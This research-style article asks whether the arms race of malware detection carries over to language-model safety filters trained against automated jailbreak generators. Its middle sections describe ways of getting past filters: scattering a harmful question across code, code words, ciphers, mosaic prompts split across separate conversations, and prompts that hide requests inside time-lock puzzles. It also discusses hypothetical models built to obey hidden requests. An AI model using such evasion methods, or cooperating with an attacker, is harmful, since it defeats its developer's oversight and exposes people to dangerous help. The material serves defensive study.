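# Training language-model filters against automated attackers: does the arms race of malware detection carry over?

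## Malware detectors, language-model filters and the question

Malware is harmful software, such as a program that steals passwords or encrypts a victim's files for ransom. Antivirus products use malware detectors, programs that classify files as harmful or harmless. Many developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now run a similar program alongside the model, called a filter (also a guardrail or safeguard classifier). The filter screens messages going to or from the model and blocks those that ask for or contain dangerous help.

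Malware authors alter their programs until antivirus software lets them through. Similarly, some users of language models write jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to give help its developer meant it to withhold. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, liken jailbreak detectors to antivirus software in that each should stop known attacks and, with luck, some unknown ones. Security researchers have long trained malware detectors on attacks from an automated adversary, but new malware has kept getting past them. Developers now train language-model filters the same way, and the question is whether they should expect the same result.

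### What a malware detector examines

The oldest detectors look for signatures, patterns that an analyst has extracted from a known malicious file. A malware author can defeat a signature by encrypting or repackaging the file, and analysts cannot keep up with the number of malicious files. *Arms Race in Adversarial Malware Detection* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2020) cites the antivirus company Kaspersky's count of more than 33 million unique malicious files in 2020. The field therefore turned to machine learning. A learned detector converts each file into a list of numbers, called features, and uses them to compute a score between 0 and 1, roughly the probability that the file is malicious. The operator sets a threshold, and the product blocks any file that scores above it.

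In static analysis, the detector reads a file without running it. One standard feature set for Windows programs records header fields, imported and exported functions, sections, text strings and some statistics on the raw bytes (*Trident*, 2026). Static analysis is quick and safe, but attackers can manipulate such features fairly easily. One common trick is packing, which hides the compressed or encrypted program inside a wrapper that unpacks it only at run time. A detector cannot simply block every packed file, because honest software companies also pack their programs to save space or hinder copying (Raff and Nicholas, 2020, *A Survey of Machine Learning Methods and Challenges for Windows Malware Classification*).

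Dynamic analysis runs the program and records what it does, usually in a sandbox, an isolated virtual machine where malware can do no damage. In *What Malware Actually Does* (2026), a sandbox runs each Windows program and reports the processes it started, the files and registry entries it touched, its calls to the operating system and its network traffic. The system represents this behaviour as a graph, extracts 55 features from it and passes them to three classifiers, which vote. Packing helps the attacker less here, because the program has to unpack itself to act. But malware can check for signs of a virtual machine and do nothing harmful when it finds them, and Raff and Nicholas report that many researchers consider an undetectable virtual machine effectively impossible to build.

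Commercial products use both. Microsoft's documentation says its Defender antivirus uses small models on the user's device that give a verdict within milliseconds, larger models in the cloud that analyze either a description of the file or the whole file, and a sandbox for suspicious files.

### What a filter examines

A filter can read the prompt, the reply, or both together. The openly released filter in *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) reads only prompts and judges each one before the model starts to answer. The operator can then block the prompt, log it or send it for review. A filter that reads replies can stop the model partway through its answer.

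Anthropic, the developer of Claude, at first used one filter for prompts and another for replies. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways around that pair. One attack scattered a harmful question over several functions in a block of code and told the model to reassemble it, so the prompt filter received only fragments. Another had the model use code words, such as "food flavorings" for chemical reagents, so the reply looked harmless to a filter that processed it without the prompt. The researchers responded with an exchange classifier, which checks the reply together with the prompt as the model produces it. Their later system also uses the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while producing each word, because a simple classifier on those takes almost no computation to run.

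A prompt is somewhat like a file that has not been run, and a reply is like the record of what the file did. Language-model filters have one advantage over malware detectors. Malware can recognise that it is running in a sandbox and hold back its harmful behaviour. An exchange classifier reads the reply itself, which is what the attacker wants, so the attacker can disguise the harmful part but cannot leave it out. The disguise also makes the model less accurate. When Cunningham and colleagues applied two such attacks to Claude Opus 4, its accuracy on a set of hard science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and to 49% with the other. The gap worried them because it suggests that attackers can find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

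Developers train a language model to refuse dangerous requests, and a filter is a separate classifier that can block the exchange whatever the model does. For *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic tested a version of Claude with and without filters on 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts. The filters cut the attack success rate, the share of attempts that got past the defence, from 86% to 4.4%. Retraining a frontier model is slow and expensive, as Piet and colleagues note, so its refusals may lag months behind the newest jailbreaks. A developer can retrain a small separate classifier far more often.

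The filter and the model's own refusals overlap, however. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026), researchers set five monitors to flag 1% of a pool of harmless prompts. Each monitor's catch rate was 1.1 to 3.2 times as high on test requests that the model refused as on those it answered. A filter may therefore be weakest on the requests that the model answers, where it is the only defence.

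### One round of adversarial training

Adversarial training means training a detector on attacks against itself. It needs an attack generator, a program that automatically produces disguised harmful inputs. The generator repeatedly alters a harmful example until a version gets past the detector or the generator runs out of tries. The developer collects the versions that passed, labels them harmful, adds them to the training data and retrains the detector. The generator then starts again on the retrained detector, and the cycle repeats for as many rounds as the developer's resources allow. Theorists write this contest as a minimax formula.

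The attacker's alterations are limited because a changed program must still do its damage and a disguised prompt must still convey the same request. Otherwise, getting past the detector or filter gains the attacker nothing.

*DARWIN* (Qi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a filter in this way. Its generator keeps a growing pool of disguises and adds them to a prompt one at a time until the filter misclassifies it. The last version goes into the training set even if the filter still classifies it correctly. Harmless prompts are disguised in the same way, because a filter trained on disguises only in harmful prompts could learn to block anything with an odd format. The training set also includes the plain version of every prompt, so that the filter does not get worse at ordinary requests.

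### Counting the errors

The false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that a detector blocks, and the false negative rate is the share of harmful inputs that it lets through. Suppose a filter screens 10 million exchanges a day, of which 1,000 are attacks, and has a false positive rate of 0.1% and a false negative rate of 5%. It blocks 950 attacks and misses 50, but it also blocks about 10,000 harmless exchanges. Only about 9% of the exchanges it blocks are attacks, even though both error rates are low.

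Security researchers call neglecting this arithmetic the base-rate fallacy. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) describes a detector that catches 99% of attacks with 1% false positives. If there is one attack for every 100 harmless inputs, it raises 100 false alarms for every 99 attacks it catches. In *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, Erbacher (2022) revisits Stefan Axelsson's 2000 warning about intrusion detectors and finds that most machine-learning versions still raise on the order of one false alarm per hundred harmless events.

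Filter developers have pushed the rate well below that. Anthropic measured 0.38% extra refusals for the improved version of its first system, and its *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the successor wrongly blocked 0.05% of harmless queries over a month of real traffic. At the volume in the example, those rates amount to 38,000 and 5,000 wrongful blocks a day. Such figures depend on whose traffic the developer counts. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, the thresholds that flagged 1% of one collection of harmless chats flagged between 2.0% and 3.6% of another.

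An operator who lowers the threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more honest users. Microsoft's *Detonating a bad rabbit* (2017) describes how, on October 24, 2017, a user in St. Petersburg downloaded newly released ransomware disguised as a Flash update. Several of the company's cloud models found the file suspicious, but the probabilities they gave were below the threshold for blocking it. Microsoft credits its sandbox-based models with protecting customers.

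A false negative rate is also an average over the attacks the tester happened to use. The 50 misses in the example could be unrelated, or they could all belong to one attack family, a group of attacks that disguise harmful content with the same kind of change. In the second case, anyone who learns the trick may get through nearly every time, even though the measured rate is only 5%.

### The malware pattern in three claims

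What happened in malware detection can be split into three claims, each of which researchers can test on filters:

- (a) Training protects against the attacks the generator makes and much less against new families.
- (b) The defender cannot test against a family that does not yet exist.
- (c) The contest therefore continues after release, with the attacker moving second.

For malware, claim (a) has a good deal of support. Li and colleagues review experiments in which a detector hardened against one attack failed against others. Training on a mixture of attacks protected more widely, but the detector still failed against malware that imitates harmless files and against other mixtures of attacks. Their explanation is that an effective defence often requires knowing every kind of change the attacker can make, and defenders rarely do. To test the claim on a filter, a developer can keep one family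 of attacks out of training and see how many attacks from that family get through. The claim would fail if the filter caught them about as well as familiar ones. Qi and colleagues hope for a similar result. They disguise harmless prompts as well as harmful ones so that the filter learns to judge a prompt by its intent rather than its form.

Claim (b) is close to true by definition. A zero-day attack here means one from a family the defender has not seen, so it cannot be in the defender's test set. The open question is how good a substitute the defender can find. One option is to test on held-out attacks, and another is to test on attacks that were missed when they first appeared. *EMBER2024* (2025), a collection of 3.2 million files, includes a set of malware that no antivirus product detected at first. Testing on such files measures how well a detector handles real surprises, but only those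 that have already happened.

Claim (c) is about the order of moves. A defender has to settle on a detector before releasing it, and the attacker can then probe it and design an adaptive attack, one aimed at that particular defence. Li and colleagues trace this sequence for PDFrate, a detector of malicious PDF files. Attackers beat it by practising on substitute models. Defenders responded with a group of varied classifiers, attackers evaded those too, and defenders moved to features based on what the scripts inside a document do. That last detector was among the best available when they wrote, though it raised many false alarms. Cunningham and colleagues expect attackers to adapt to filters in the same way, and Piet and colleagues found that a fixed jailbreak detector misses more attacks over the months, as malware detectors do. Still, the "therefore" in (c) depends on (a). If training carried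 over well to new families, the attacker would still move second but would find little to exploit.

### Attacking one's own product

The main reason to expect a different outcome for filters is that developers can red-team them before release, either by attacking the filters themselves or by inviting others to do so. Developers can then see some attacks in private, while they can still retrain the filter. Anthropic discovered the scattered questions and code words that defeated its first filters in its own testing, and developed the exchange classifier in response.

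Yet an antivirus maker can do this too. In *How to Train your Antivirus*, Tsingenopoulos, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2024) attacked a model that reads sandbox reports as part of a widely used commercial antivirus. The maker had supplied the model for the purpose. Their generator learned by trial and error which report entries to add or replace, such as the names of files written or registry keys read, under rules meant to keep the malware working. Against the original model, it succeeded 74% of the time with up to 1,000 changes and 80% with up to 2,000. After 15 rounds of training, the team trained a new generator from scratch against the hardened model, and it succeeded 0% and 1.6% of the time at the same limits. Accuracy on unaltered files did not fall. Editing the reports instead of the programs themselves cut a training session from an estimated seven years to 45 hours.

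That near-perfect result holds only for the listed changes. The researchers did not consider attackers who rewrite a program's source code, and they warn that adversarial training can fail to strengthen a detector against attacks it did not train on, or even weaken it. The possible changes are probably harder to list for language, because people can rephrase a request in ways that nobody has catalogued. Qi and colleagues estimate that applying up to three of 200 disguises in sequence gives about 8 million combinations. Filter developers can test their own detector before release, but so can antivirus developers. Filter developers benefit more from this access only if the attacks they find in testing predict later attacks better than they have for malware, and that has to be measured.

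## What theory predicts

### The minimax formula

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the contest of adversarial training as one formula:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\,\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\right]$$

In this formula, $x$ is an input and $y$ is its correct label, here harmful or harmless. The attacker adds a change $\delta$ from $S$, the set of changes it can make. The detector's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, are $\theta$. The loss $L$ measures the detector's error, and is near zero for a confident right answer and large for a confident wrong one. The inner $\max$ finds the allowed change that makes the detector most wrong about $x$. $\mathbb{E}$ averages this worst loss over $\mathcal{D}$, the population of inputs and labels. The outer $\min$ is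 training, which searches for the parameters that make this average as small as possible.

If training brings the average close to zero, almost no change in $S$ fools the detector, whatever method the attacker uses to find one. The formula does not cover changes outside $S$.

Mądry and colleagues worked on images, where $S$ contains small adjustments to the pixels. *Adversarial Deep Learning for Robust Detection of Binary Encoded Malware* (Al-Dujaili, Huang and colleagues, 2018) adapted the formula to programs. It represents each program as a list of ones and zeros that record which features the program has. The attacker may add features but never remove any, since removal could break the program. If there are three possible features and a program has only the first, the attacker can choose among four versions, counting the original. If a program lacks 100 features, there are $2^{100}$ versions,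 about $10^{30}$.

No generator can try every version in $S$. It tries the ones that seem most promising, so in practice the inner maximum covers only those. The generator can miss a successful attack that lies in an unsearched part of $S$ or outside $S$.

Better searching helps with attacks inside $S$. Mądry and colleagues started their search from 100,000 random points around each of five images and reached very similar losses every time, which suggests that a simple search gets close to the worst case. They could not exclude rare exceptions, and they tested images, whose pixels vary smoothly, whereas programs and sentences change in jumps. Li, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *PAD*, point out that the usual searches for malware are rules of thumb without any guarantee. They add a second detector that flags files unlike ordinary ones, designed so that the search provably converges under some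 smoothness conditions. On one collection of Android apps, the combined system stayed above 83% accuracy against 27 attacks. The exception was an attack that copies features from several harmless apps and keeps whichever version gets through.

Better searching does not help against attacks outside $S$, because a generator with 200 disguises cannot produce any others. The near-perfect result of Tsingenopoulos and colleagues therefore holds only for the changes they listed.

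### When training carries over

Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, asked what a defender can expect when the real attacker has more options than the training attacker. Let $S$ be the set of changes the training attacker can make, and let $T$, which contains $S$, be the set the real attacker can make. The worst-case loss on $T$ is then at least the worst-case loss on $S$, because every change in $S$ is also in $T$. This nearly trivial result doesn't show whether the difference is tiny or enormous.

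Their main theorem gives an upper limit on the difference:

$$L_T(f) - L_S(f) \;\le\; \rho\,\sigma\, V(h, T)$$

The classifier $f$ first uses $h$ to turn the input into a list of internal numbers, then uses a simpler step to turn those numbers into a label. The quantity $V(h,T)$, which Dai and colleagues call variation, measures how far the internal numbers can move when the attacker swaps one allowed version of an input for another, averaged over inputs. The constants $\rho$ and $\sigma$ limit how sharply the loss and the output of the second step can change as a result.

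The theorem suggests when a language-model filter's training will carry over to new disguises. Suppose a user writes a dangerous request in a cipher that appeared nowhere in training. If the filter computes nearly the same internal numbers for the ciphered request as for the plain one, it will treat the two alike, and the training carries over. If the filter cannot decode the cipher, the numbers may be far apart, and the theorem gives no useful guarantee. Training a filter to recognise the request under the disguise is an attempt to keep $V$ small.

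$V$ depends on $T$, which the defender does not know. Dai and colleagues therefore assume that if a classifier's internal values vary little under the known changes, they will also vary fairly little under the unknown ones. They penalise this variation during training, which improved resistance to unforeseen attacks in their image experiments. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) extends the idea to a defender who keeps retraining. It bounds the gap in loss between two attacks by how far each can move the classifier's output scores, and suggests that holding those scores steady should help against later attacks and preserve protection against earlier ones.

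The assumption is reasonable for a new attack that resembles the old ones, but it can fail. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) tested 32 attacks of five types on image classifiers and found that training against one type sometimes made a classifier weaker against another. So theory does not establish claim (a), that training protects much less against new families. Training may carry over well or badly, depending on how the detector represents its inputs.

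### Why moving second helps

In the minimax formula the defender's $\min$ stands outside the attacker's $\max$, which means that the defender chooses first and the attacker replies. The order matters. Suppose a filter can check for only one of two disguises. If the attacker has to commit first, the filter checks for that disguise and no attack succeeds. If the filter commits first, the attacker uses the other disguise and every attack succeeds. In general, with $a$ for the attacker's choice,

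$$\min_{\theta}\max_{a} L(\theta,a) \;\ge\; \max_{a}\min_{\theta} L(\theta,a)$$

The left side is the defender's loss when the defender goes first, and the right side is its loss when the attacker does. Going first never lowers the defender's loss in such a contest and often raises it.

Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, measured the effect on spam. They began with a standard filter that did not account for spammers' reactions. A simulated spammer then studied the filter and chose the changes that would get each message through with the smallest loss of points. In one version, the spammer could only add words, losing 1 point per word and gaining 20 for each spam message delivered, so adding more than 20 words to a message was never worthwhile. Finally, the researchers adapted the filter to counter the spammer, giving it full knowledge of the spammer's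 method.

The collection held 481 spam messages, of which the original filter missed 94. It missed all 481 after the spammer adapted, but only 93 after the filter adapted in turn, so the side that moved last had the advantage. The filter recovered less when the spammer could replace words with synonyms. In that case, misses rose to 408 and then fell only to 164.

The researchers also let the spammer and the filter keep playing, and the two never reached a stable state. Words that looked innocent in one round became suspicious once the spammer had used them, so the spammer dropped them, and after a while they looked innocent again. The filter's performance swung between two levels. This simulation is a small-scale example of claim (c), although it assumes for simplicity that the spammer always models the filter as a basic one.

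A defender who has to move first can still plan for the attacker's reply. *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems* (Brückner and Scheffer, 2011) treats the filter as the leader in a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits and the other sees that choice before responding. The follower only has to find the best reply to a fixed filter. The leader has to work out the follower's best reply to every filter it might choose, then pick the one for which that reply does the least damage. Such two-level problems are NP-hard even when all the formulas are linear, which means that nobody knows a method that solves every large case quickly.

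Adversarial training is a rough way to solve the leader's problem. The generator plays the follower in private, and the developer adjusts the filter before committing to it. This works to the extent that the generator's options match the real attacker's.

Brückner and Scheffer also question whether the defender should always assume a worst-case attacker. In the minimax formula the attacker wants only to maximise the defender's loss, but real spammers want to make money, and changing a message costs them something. The researchers trained several filters on old email and tested them on email from later months and years. The filter that modelled the sender as having its own goals and costs did significantly better than the worst-case filter in 48 comparisons and significantly worse in 9. The test was easier than a real contest, however, because the spam came from archives and nobody had written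 it to defeat these filters.

Both games favour the attacker by giving the second mover full information. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek call perfect knowledge an unrealistic assumption and study how an attacker can learn enough about a classifier to attack it. Someone attacking a private filter may see only which messages it blocks, and every probe takes time and risks attention. Secrecy therefore makes the second move slower and riskier, but doesn't prevent it. An open filter such as HaloGuard lacks this protection, because anyone can download it and practise on it unobserved.

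### Ten attack families

A made-up example shows what the order of moves does to a test score. Suppose there are ten attack families and the developer's generator covers six. After training, attacks from those six succeed 2% of the time, and attacks from the other four succeed 50% of the time. A benchmark that gives each family equal weight reports

$$\frac{6\times 2\% + 4\times 50\%}{10} = 21.2\%$$

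That is the success rate of an attacker who picks a family at random. An attacker who chooses last, after finding out which families work, uses one of the four and succeeds 50% of the time. A developer who tests only on the six familiar families will report a success rate of 2%.

Now let the developer add more families to the generator, each of which drops to 2% once the generator covers it.

| Families covered | Success on the rest | Benchmark average | Attacker who chooses last |
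|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 50% | 21.2% | 50% |
| 9 | 50% | 6.8% | 50% |
| 10 | none left | 2% | 2% |
| 6 | 5% | 3.2% | 5% |

Covering nine families instead of six cuts the benchmark average by two thirds but doesn't affect an attacker who chooses last. That attacker loses the advantage only when the tenth family is also covered, and in practice nobody knows how many families there are. The last row shows the hopeful case, where the generator still covers only six families but training carries over to the rest, so choosing last gains the attacker very little.

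The attacker does not need to know in advance which families work. In the first row, an attacker who makes one attempt from each of the ten families has about a 94% chance of succeeding at least once, if the attempts are independent. A success rate per attempt therefore means little without knowing how many attempts the attacker can make.

### Cohen's proof

The games don't settle whether a defender with unlimited skill could build a detector that makes no errors. Fred Cohen, who pioneered the formal study of computer viruses, showed in the 1980s that this is impossible. Cohen defined a virus as a program that infects other programs by copying itself into them, possibly in altered form.

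*Cure of Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1984) proves by contradiction that no program can always tell correctly whether another program is a virus. Suppose that a program D could. Someone could then write a program that contains D and runs D on its own code. If D returns "virus", the program does nothing harmful. If D returns "not a virus", the program infects other files. Either answer is wrong, so D cannot exist. Computer scientists call such a problem undecidable, meaning that no procedure gives the right answer in every case.

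The proof makes demanding assumptions. D must be right about every possible program, always finish, and never answer "unsure". The virus writer must be able to put D, or a copy of it, inside the virus. The proof also assumes a computer with unlimited memory. Evans notes in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* that every real computer has finite memory, so in principle one could run a program until it stops or returns to an earlier state. In practice this is hopeless, because a machine with 16 kilobytes of memory has $2^{131{,}072}$ possible states, a number with more than 39,000 digits.

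Cohen also reached the more practical conclusion that a defender can build a scheme to detect any particular virus, and an attacker can write a virus that evades any particular scheme. In Cohen's example, a virus marks infected files with the number 1234567 on the first line. A defender can refuse to run files with that mark, but an attacker who knows this can change the mark to 123456, so the side that moves second has the advantage.

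### Judging text by its meaning

In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) apply this kind of argument to language models. They start from Rice's theorem (1953), which generalises the same difficulty. It shows that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. Prompts and replies can contain programs, so no filter can correctly judge all of them by what those programs would do. Like Cohen's proof, their argument assumes unlimited memory, and they acknowledge that it does not strictly apply to real computers.

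Their second theorem does cover texts of limited length. It rests on four assumptions:

- The model can apply any reversible transformation that the user describes, such as a cipher, to its own reply.
- The user may know how to undo the transformation.
- A forbidden text remains forbidden after the transformation, because the user can recover it.
- The filter sees only the reply and does not know which transformation the user chose.

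For any forbidden text and any permitted one, such as a cake recipe, some transformation turns the forbidden text into the permitted one. The filter cannot rule out that the user asked for that transformation, so it has to forbid the recipe as well. The same reasoning applies to every other permitted text, so a consistent filter must forbid everything or permit everything.

The conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because it depends on forbidding a text whenever a harmful reading of it is possible, however unlikely. To produce that exact cake recipe, the attacker would already have to know the forbidden text. Glukhov and colleagues recognise that attackers normally need a general method such as encryption, and encrypted text looks like gibberish. A filter can block gibberish, though this inconveniences honest users who want encoded text.

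The last assumption also fails for some current filters. Glukhov and colleagues say that the strict result does not apply to a filter that sees the prompt and reply together. Anthropic's exchange classifier is such a filter. If the user explains the code in the prompt, the filter has the key too. But the prompt could describe the code in a complicated program whose effect is hard to predict, which brings back the difficulty behind Rice's theorem.

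Another of their attacks, the mosaic prompt, gets past even a filter that judges every exchange correctly. The attacker divides a harmful task into harmless parts, requests each part in a separate conversation and assembles the answers. The attacker must know how to divide the task and how the parts fit together, which can be a serious obstacle. For example, an attacker can get every letter of the alphabet from a model, but would already need to know the forbidden text to put the letters in the right order.

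### Filters weaker than the model

To keep running costs low, a filter usually does far less computation than the model it guards. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove that an attacker can exploit this difference. Their proof uses a time-lock puzzle, a message that is quick to lock but slow to open because the solver has to carry out many steps in sequence, which more machines cannot speed up.

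The attacker encrypts a harmful request, using the solution to such a puzzle as the key. Together, the puzzle and the encrypted request look like a string of random digits. A text generator normally uses random digits to choose each word. The attacker gives it this string instead, and it produces an innocent-looking prompt with the request hidden in its choice of words. The model recovers the digits from the words, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out. A filter that lacks the time to solve the puzzle cannot distinguish this prompt from an innocent one.

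This result assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which cryptographers believe but have not proved. The filter must run much faster than the model and be unable to look inside it, and there must be a great many possible innocent prompts. The model must also have a built-in routine for recovering and obeying hidden requests. Ball and colleagues prove that such models exist, but concede that the models' behaviour may be contrived. Two further theorems extend the result to much slower filters, which may run for any polynomial time (roughly, any practical amount of time). These theorems need weaker cryptographic assumptions, but they require the model to cooperate with the attacker, through a shared secret key in one case and a published key in the other.

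A fourth theorem concerns filters that read replies. For any model, there is another model and a definition of harm such that no efficient filter can tell the second model's harmful replies from the first model's safe ones, even if the filter runs for longer than the model. The theorem again assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, and also that the harm is very hard to recognise. Ball and colleagues give the example of a complex business plan that subtly leads a company to exclude certain customers. They note that a filter is easy to build where harm is easy to recognise. The theorem is therefore more worrying for subtle manipulation than for step-by-step instructions that a chemist could recognise at once as harmful.

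The theorems of Ball and colleagues support the claim that no filter outside a model works for every possible model. The researchers go further and conclude that no such filter can make a model safe. Their theorems about prompts also don't cover classifiers that read the model's internal activations, as Anthropic's later system does. The researchers defend contrived examples by pointing to the 2016 theft of more than $60 million from a program on the Ethereum network, through a flaw that had once seemed purely theoretical. A milder version of their attack needs no cryptography, only a cipher that a large model can read and a small filter cannot.

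### From imperfect to good enough

These theorems rule out a perfect filter, but they do not imply that filters must fail in practice. Cohen's proof shows that every detector gets at least one program wrong, which is true whether it errs on one program in a trillion or on half of them. As Evans points out, the result does not exclude detectors that are right nearly all the time. Both of Glukhov and colleagues' impossibility theorems likewise rule out certainty without giving an error rate.

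The work of Ball and colleagues, by contrast, implies a success rate for attacks. Against their special model, disguised prompts get through the filter about as often as innocent ones and take little computation to produce. It remains uncertain how closely any real model resembles theirs.

Whether a detector is good enough depends on how much effort a successful attack takes. An attacker needs two attempts on average at a success rate of 50%, and fifty at 2%. If the operator closes an account after five blocked attempts, and the attempts are independent, the attacker has a 97% chance of succeeding before the account is closed at the 50% rate and about a 10% chance at the 2% rate. The second filter is still imperfect, but it is a much greater obstacle. Cohen made a similar point about viruses in 1984. An attacker who knows the alarm threshold can keep a virus below it, but the virus then spreads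 more slowly.

Low success rates can mislead in the other direction, because attackers share what they find. If a new attack family takes 1,000 hours to discover and 1,000 people then use it, that is one hour of discovery work per user. The defender needs new families to take a lot of effort to find, or needs to block them before many people can use them. Researchers need to measure how that effort changes as both sides gain computing power.

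Theory therefore doesn't rule out a detector that is good enough in practice, but it doesn't show that anyone can build one. Whether a detector is good enough depends on two quantities that no theorem provides: how often attacks from an uncovered family succeed (50% or 5% in the ten-family example) and how much effort it takes to find such a family.

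## Experiments that train malware detectors on generated attacks

### The altered program must still run

Someone attacking an image classifier can adjust any pixel slightly, and the image will still show the same thing. But a program consists of bytes, which are numbers from 0 to 255, and adding one to an instruction byte can turn it into an unrelated instruction. Lucas, Pai and colleagues (2023) warn in *Adversarial Training for Raw-Binary Malware Classifiers* that changing a single byte without regard to the rest would probably make the whole program useless.

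A second difficulty is that most detectors judge a program's features, not the program itself. An attack generator can easily find which features to change to lower the detector's score. Finding a working program that has the new features is much harder, and sometimes no such program exists. For example, no real program would produce a sandbox report that shows it writing a file under one name and then successfully running that file under another name that appears nowhere else. Changing one feature can also change others. If the features record single calls to the operating system as well as pairs and triples of successive calls, inserting one call alters several features at once.

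Many experimenters therefore let the generator add features but never remove them. Allowing removals makes it more likely that the altered program will stop working. Li, Li and colleagues (2020), in *A Framework for Enhancing Deep Neural Networks Against Adversarial Malware*, allowed both additions and removals in Android apps, under rules meant to preserve what the apps did. They then rebuilt ten altered malicious apps and tried them in an emulator. Eight had run before the changes, but only five ran afterwards. An attack success rate measured on features alone may count some attacks that would not work.

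The gap helps the defender in one respect. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues point out that an attacker has to build a working program, while a defender can train on feature lists alone, as long as working programs could produce them.

### A generator that retrains too

Hu and Tan (2017), in *Generating Adversarial Malware Examples for Black-Box Attacks Based on GAN*, tested what happens when attacker and defender take turns retraining. They collected 180,000 programs, about 30% of them malware, and recorded which of 160 operating-system functions each one called. Their generator, a neural network called MalGAN, takes the record of one malicious program, plus random numbers for variety, and picks calls to add. The attacker cannot see inside the detector but can submit examples and observe the verdicts. The attacker trains a second network to imitate those verdicts and trains the generator to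 fool that network.

Hu and Tan tested MalGAN on six detectors, which caught 92% to 96% of unaltered test malware. After MalGAN altered the same malware, none caught more than 0.2% of it. When MalGAN and the detectors trained on separate collections of programs, the best detector caught only 2.1% of the altered malware.

They then retrained one of the detectors, a random forest (a vote among many decision trees), on MalGAN's output. The retrained detector caught 100% of those examples. When they retrained MalGAN against the new detector, detection fell to 0% after a single pass through the training data. They repeated the exchange ten times, with the same result each time.

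MalGAN never produced a new family of attacks, so this result doesn't strongly support claim (a), that training protects much less against new families. MalGAN added calls from the same list of 160 in every round, so all its attacks lay inside the set $S$ of the minimax formula. The detector had probably learned to recognise the calls that the latest version of MalGAN added most often, and the next version mostly added others.

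Hu and Tan's experiment is too narrow to establish their conclusion that machine-learning detectors can hardly work under these conditions. They retrained only one type of detector and did not report how many harmless programs it blocked afterwards. They also worked only with feature lists and never built the altered programs.

### Five ways to search for the same change

Al-Dujaili and colleagues tested whether a detector trained against one generator resists another that makes the same kind of change. Their attacker could only add calls chosen from a list of 22,761 to a Windows program. They compared five methods of choosing the calls, all guided by the gradient, which estimates how much each added call would raise the detector's error.

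Two of the methods take many small steps using fractional feature values, then round each value to 0 or 1. One rounds with a fixed cut-off and the other with random cut-offs. A third method can add several calls at each step, while a fourth adds only the most promising one. The fifth, which Grosse and colleagues had designed earlier, raises the detector's score for "harmless" instead of its overall error.

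The researchers used 38,000 programs, half of them malware. They trained six copies of a neural network, one against each of the five methods and one without attacks, then attacked every copy with all five methods. The table gives the percentage of altered malware that got past each copy.

| Trained against | Fixed rounding | Random rounding | Several calls per step | One call per step | Grosse's method |
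|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 41.7 | 99.7 |
| Fixed rounding | 6.4 | 21.1 | 7.3 | 27.4 | 99.2 |
| Random rounding | 7.0 | 5.9 | 5.9 | 6.8 | 35.0 |
| Several calls per step | 39.6 | 17.8 | 7.6 | 10.9 | 68.4 |
| One call per step | 99.5 | 99.5 | 91.8 | 7.9 | 98.6 |
| Grosse's method | 69.3 | 69.3 | 37.5 | 14.1 | 15.6 |

Every hardened copy of the detector did well against the method it had trained on. But four of the five let through more than two thirds of the malware altered by at least one other method, and the best copy still missed 35% in its worst case. The copy trained on one call per step let through 7.9% of the malware from its own generator and 99.5% from another method, so a developer who tested it only against its own generator would have overlooked the second attack.

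All five methods search the same set of possible changes, so these failures come from incomplete searching. Random rounding produces more varied examples, and the copy that used it was trained on about four times as many distinct malicious versions as the undefended copy. The method that adds one call per step produced almost no extra variety, and its copy failed most widely. However, training on the more varied examples from random rounding also raised the false positive rate to 11.8%, from 8.2% for the undefended copy. Both rates are far too high for an antivirus product.

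### Changing the bytes of real programs

Lucas and colleagues avoided the gap between programs and features by attacking detectors that read a file's raw bytes. Their attacks rewrite actual Windows programs in three ways. One replaces instructions with equivalent ones in the same place. Another moves blocks of code elsewhere and fills the space with instructions that have no effect. The third appends bytes to the end of the file, where the program never runs them. In each case, the attacker has access to the detector's internals and picks the versions that mislead it most.

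The replacement attack originally took an average of 4,424 seconds to rewrite each program, and the researchers calculated that one full pass of training at that speed would take about 31 years. They fixed inefficient code, spread the work over more than 140 parallel processes, and trained on weakened attacks that stopped after at most ten rounds of changes instead of 200. A pass then took between one and ten days. A follow-up by Lucas, Lin and colleagues, *Training Robust ML-based Raw-Binary Malware Detectors in Hours, not Months*, aims to reduce the still considerable computing time.

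The tests used the full-strength attacks on 100 malicious programs that the detector had not seen. In the best cases, training against an attack cut its success rate from 90% to 5% for moved code, from 26% to 6% for replaced instructions and from 84% to 30% for appended bytes. Training against weak attacks was enough to protect against much stronger ones. For example, training on files that had grown by 1% helped against files that had grown by 5%.

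The training attacks had to be aimed at the detector to help much. Training on code moved at random lowered the real attack's success rate only from 90% to 78%, while training on the same kind of change aimed at the detector lowered it to 13%.

Training a detector against one attack gave some protection against others. Training on moved code alone cut the success rate of replaced instructions from 26% to about 15%, and that of appended bytes from 84% to 65%. Moving code and appending bytes both insert blocks of bytes chosen to mislead the detector, and the researchers suggest that the detector learns to give such blocks less weight. Replacing instructions inserts no such blocks, and training on that attack did little against appended bytes.

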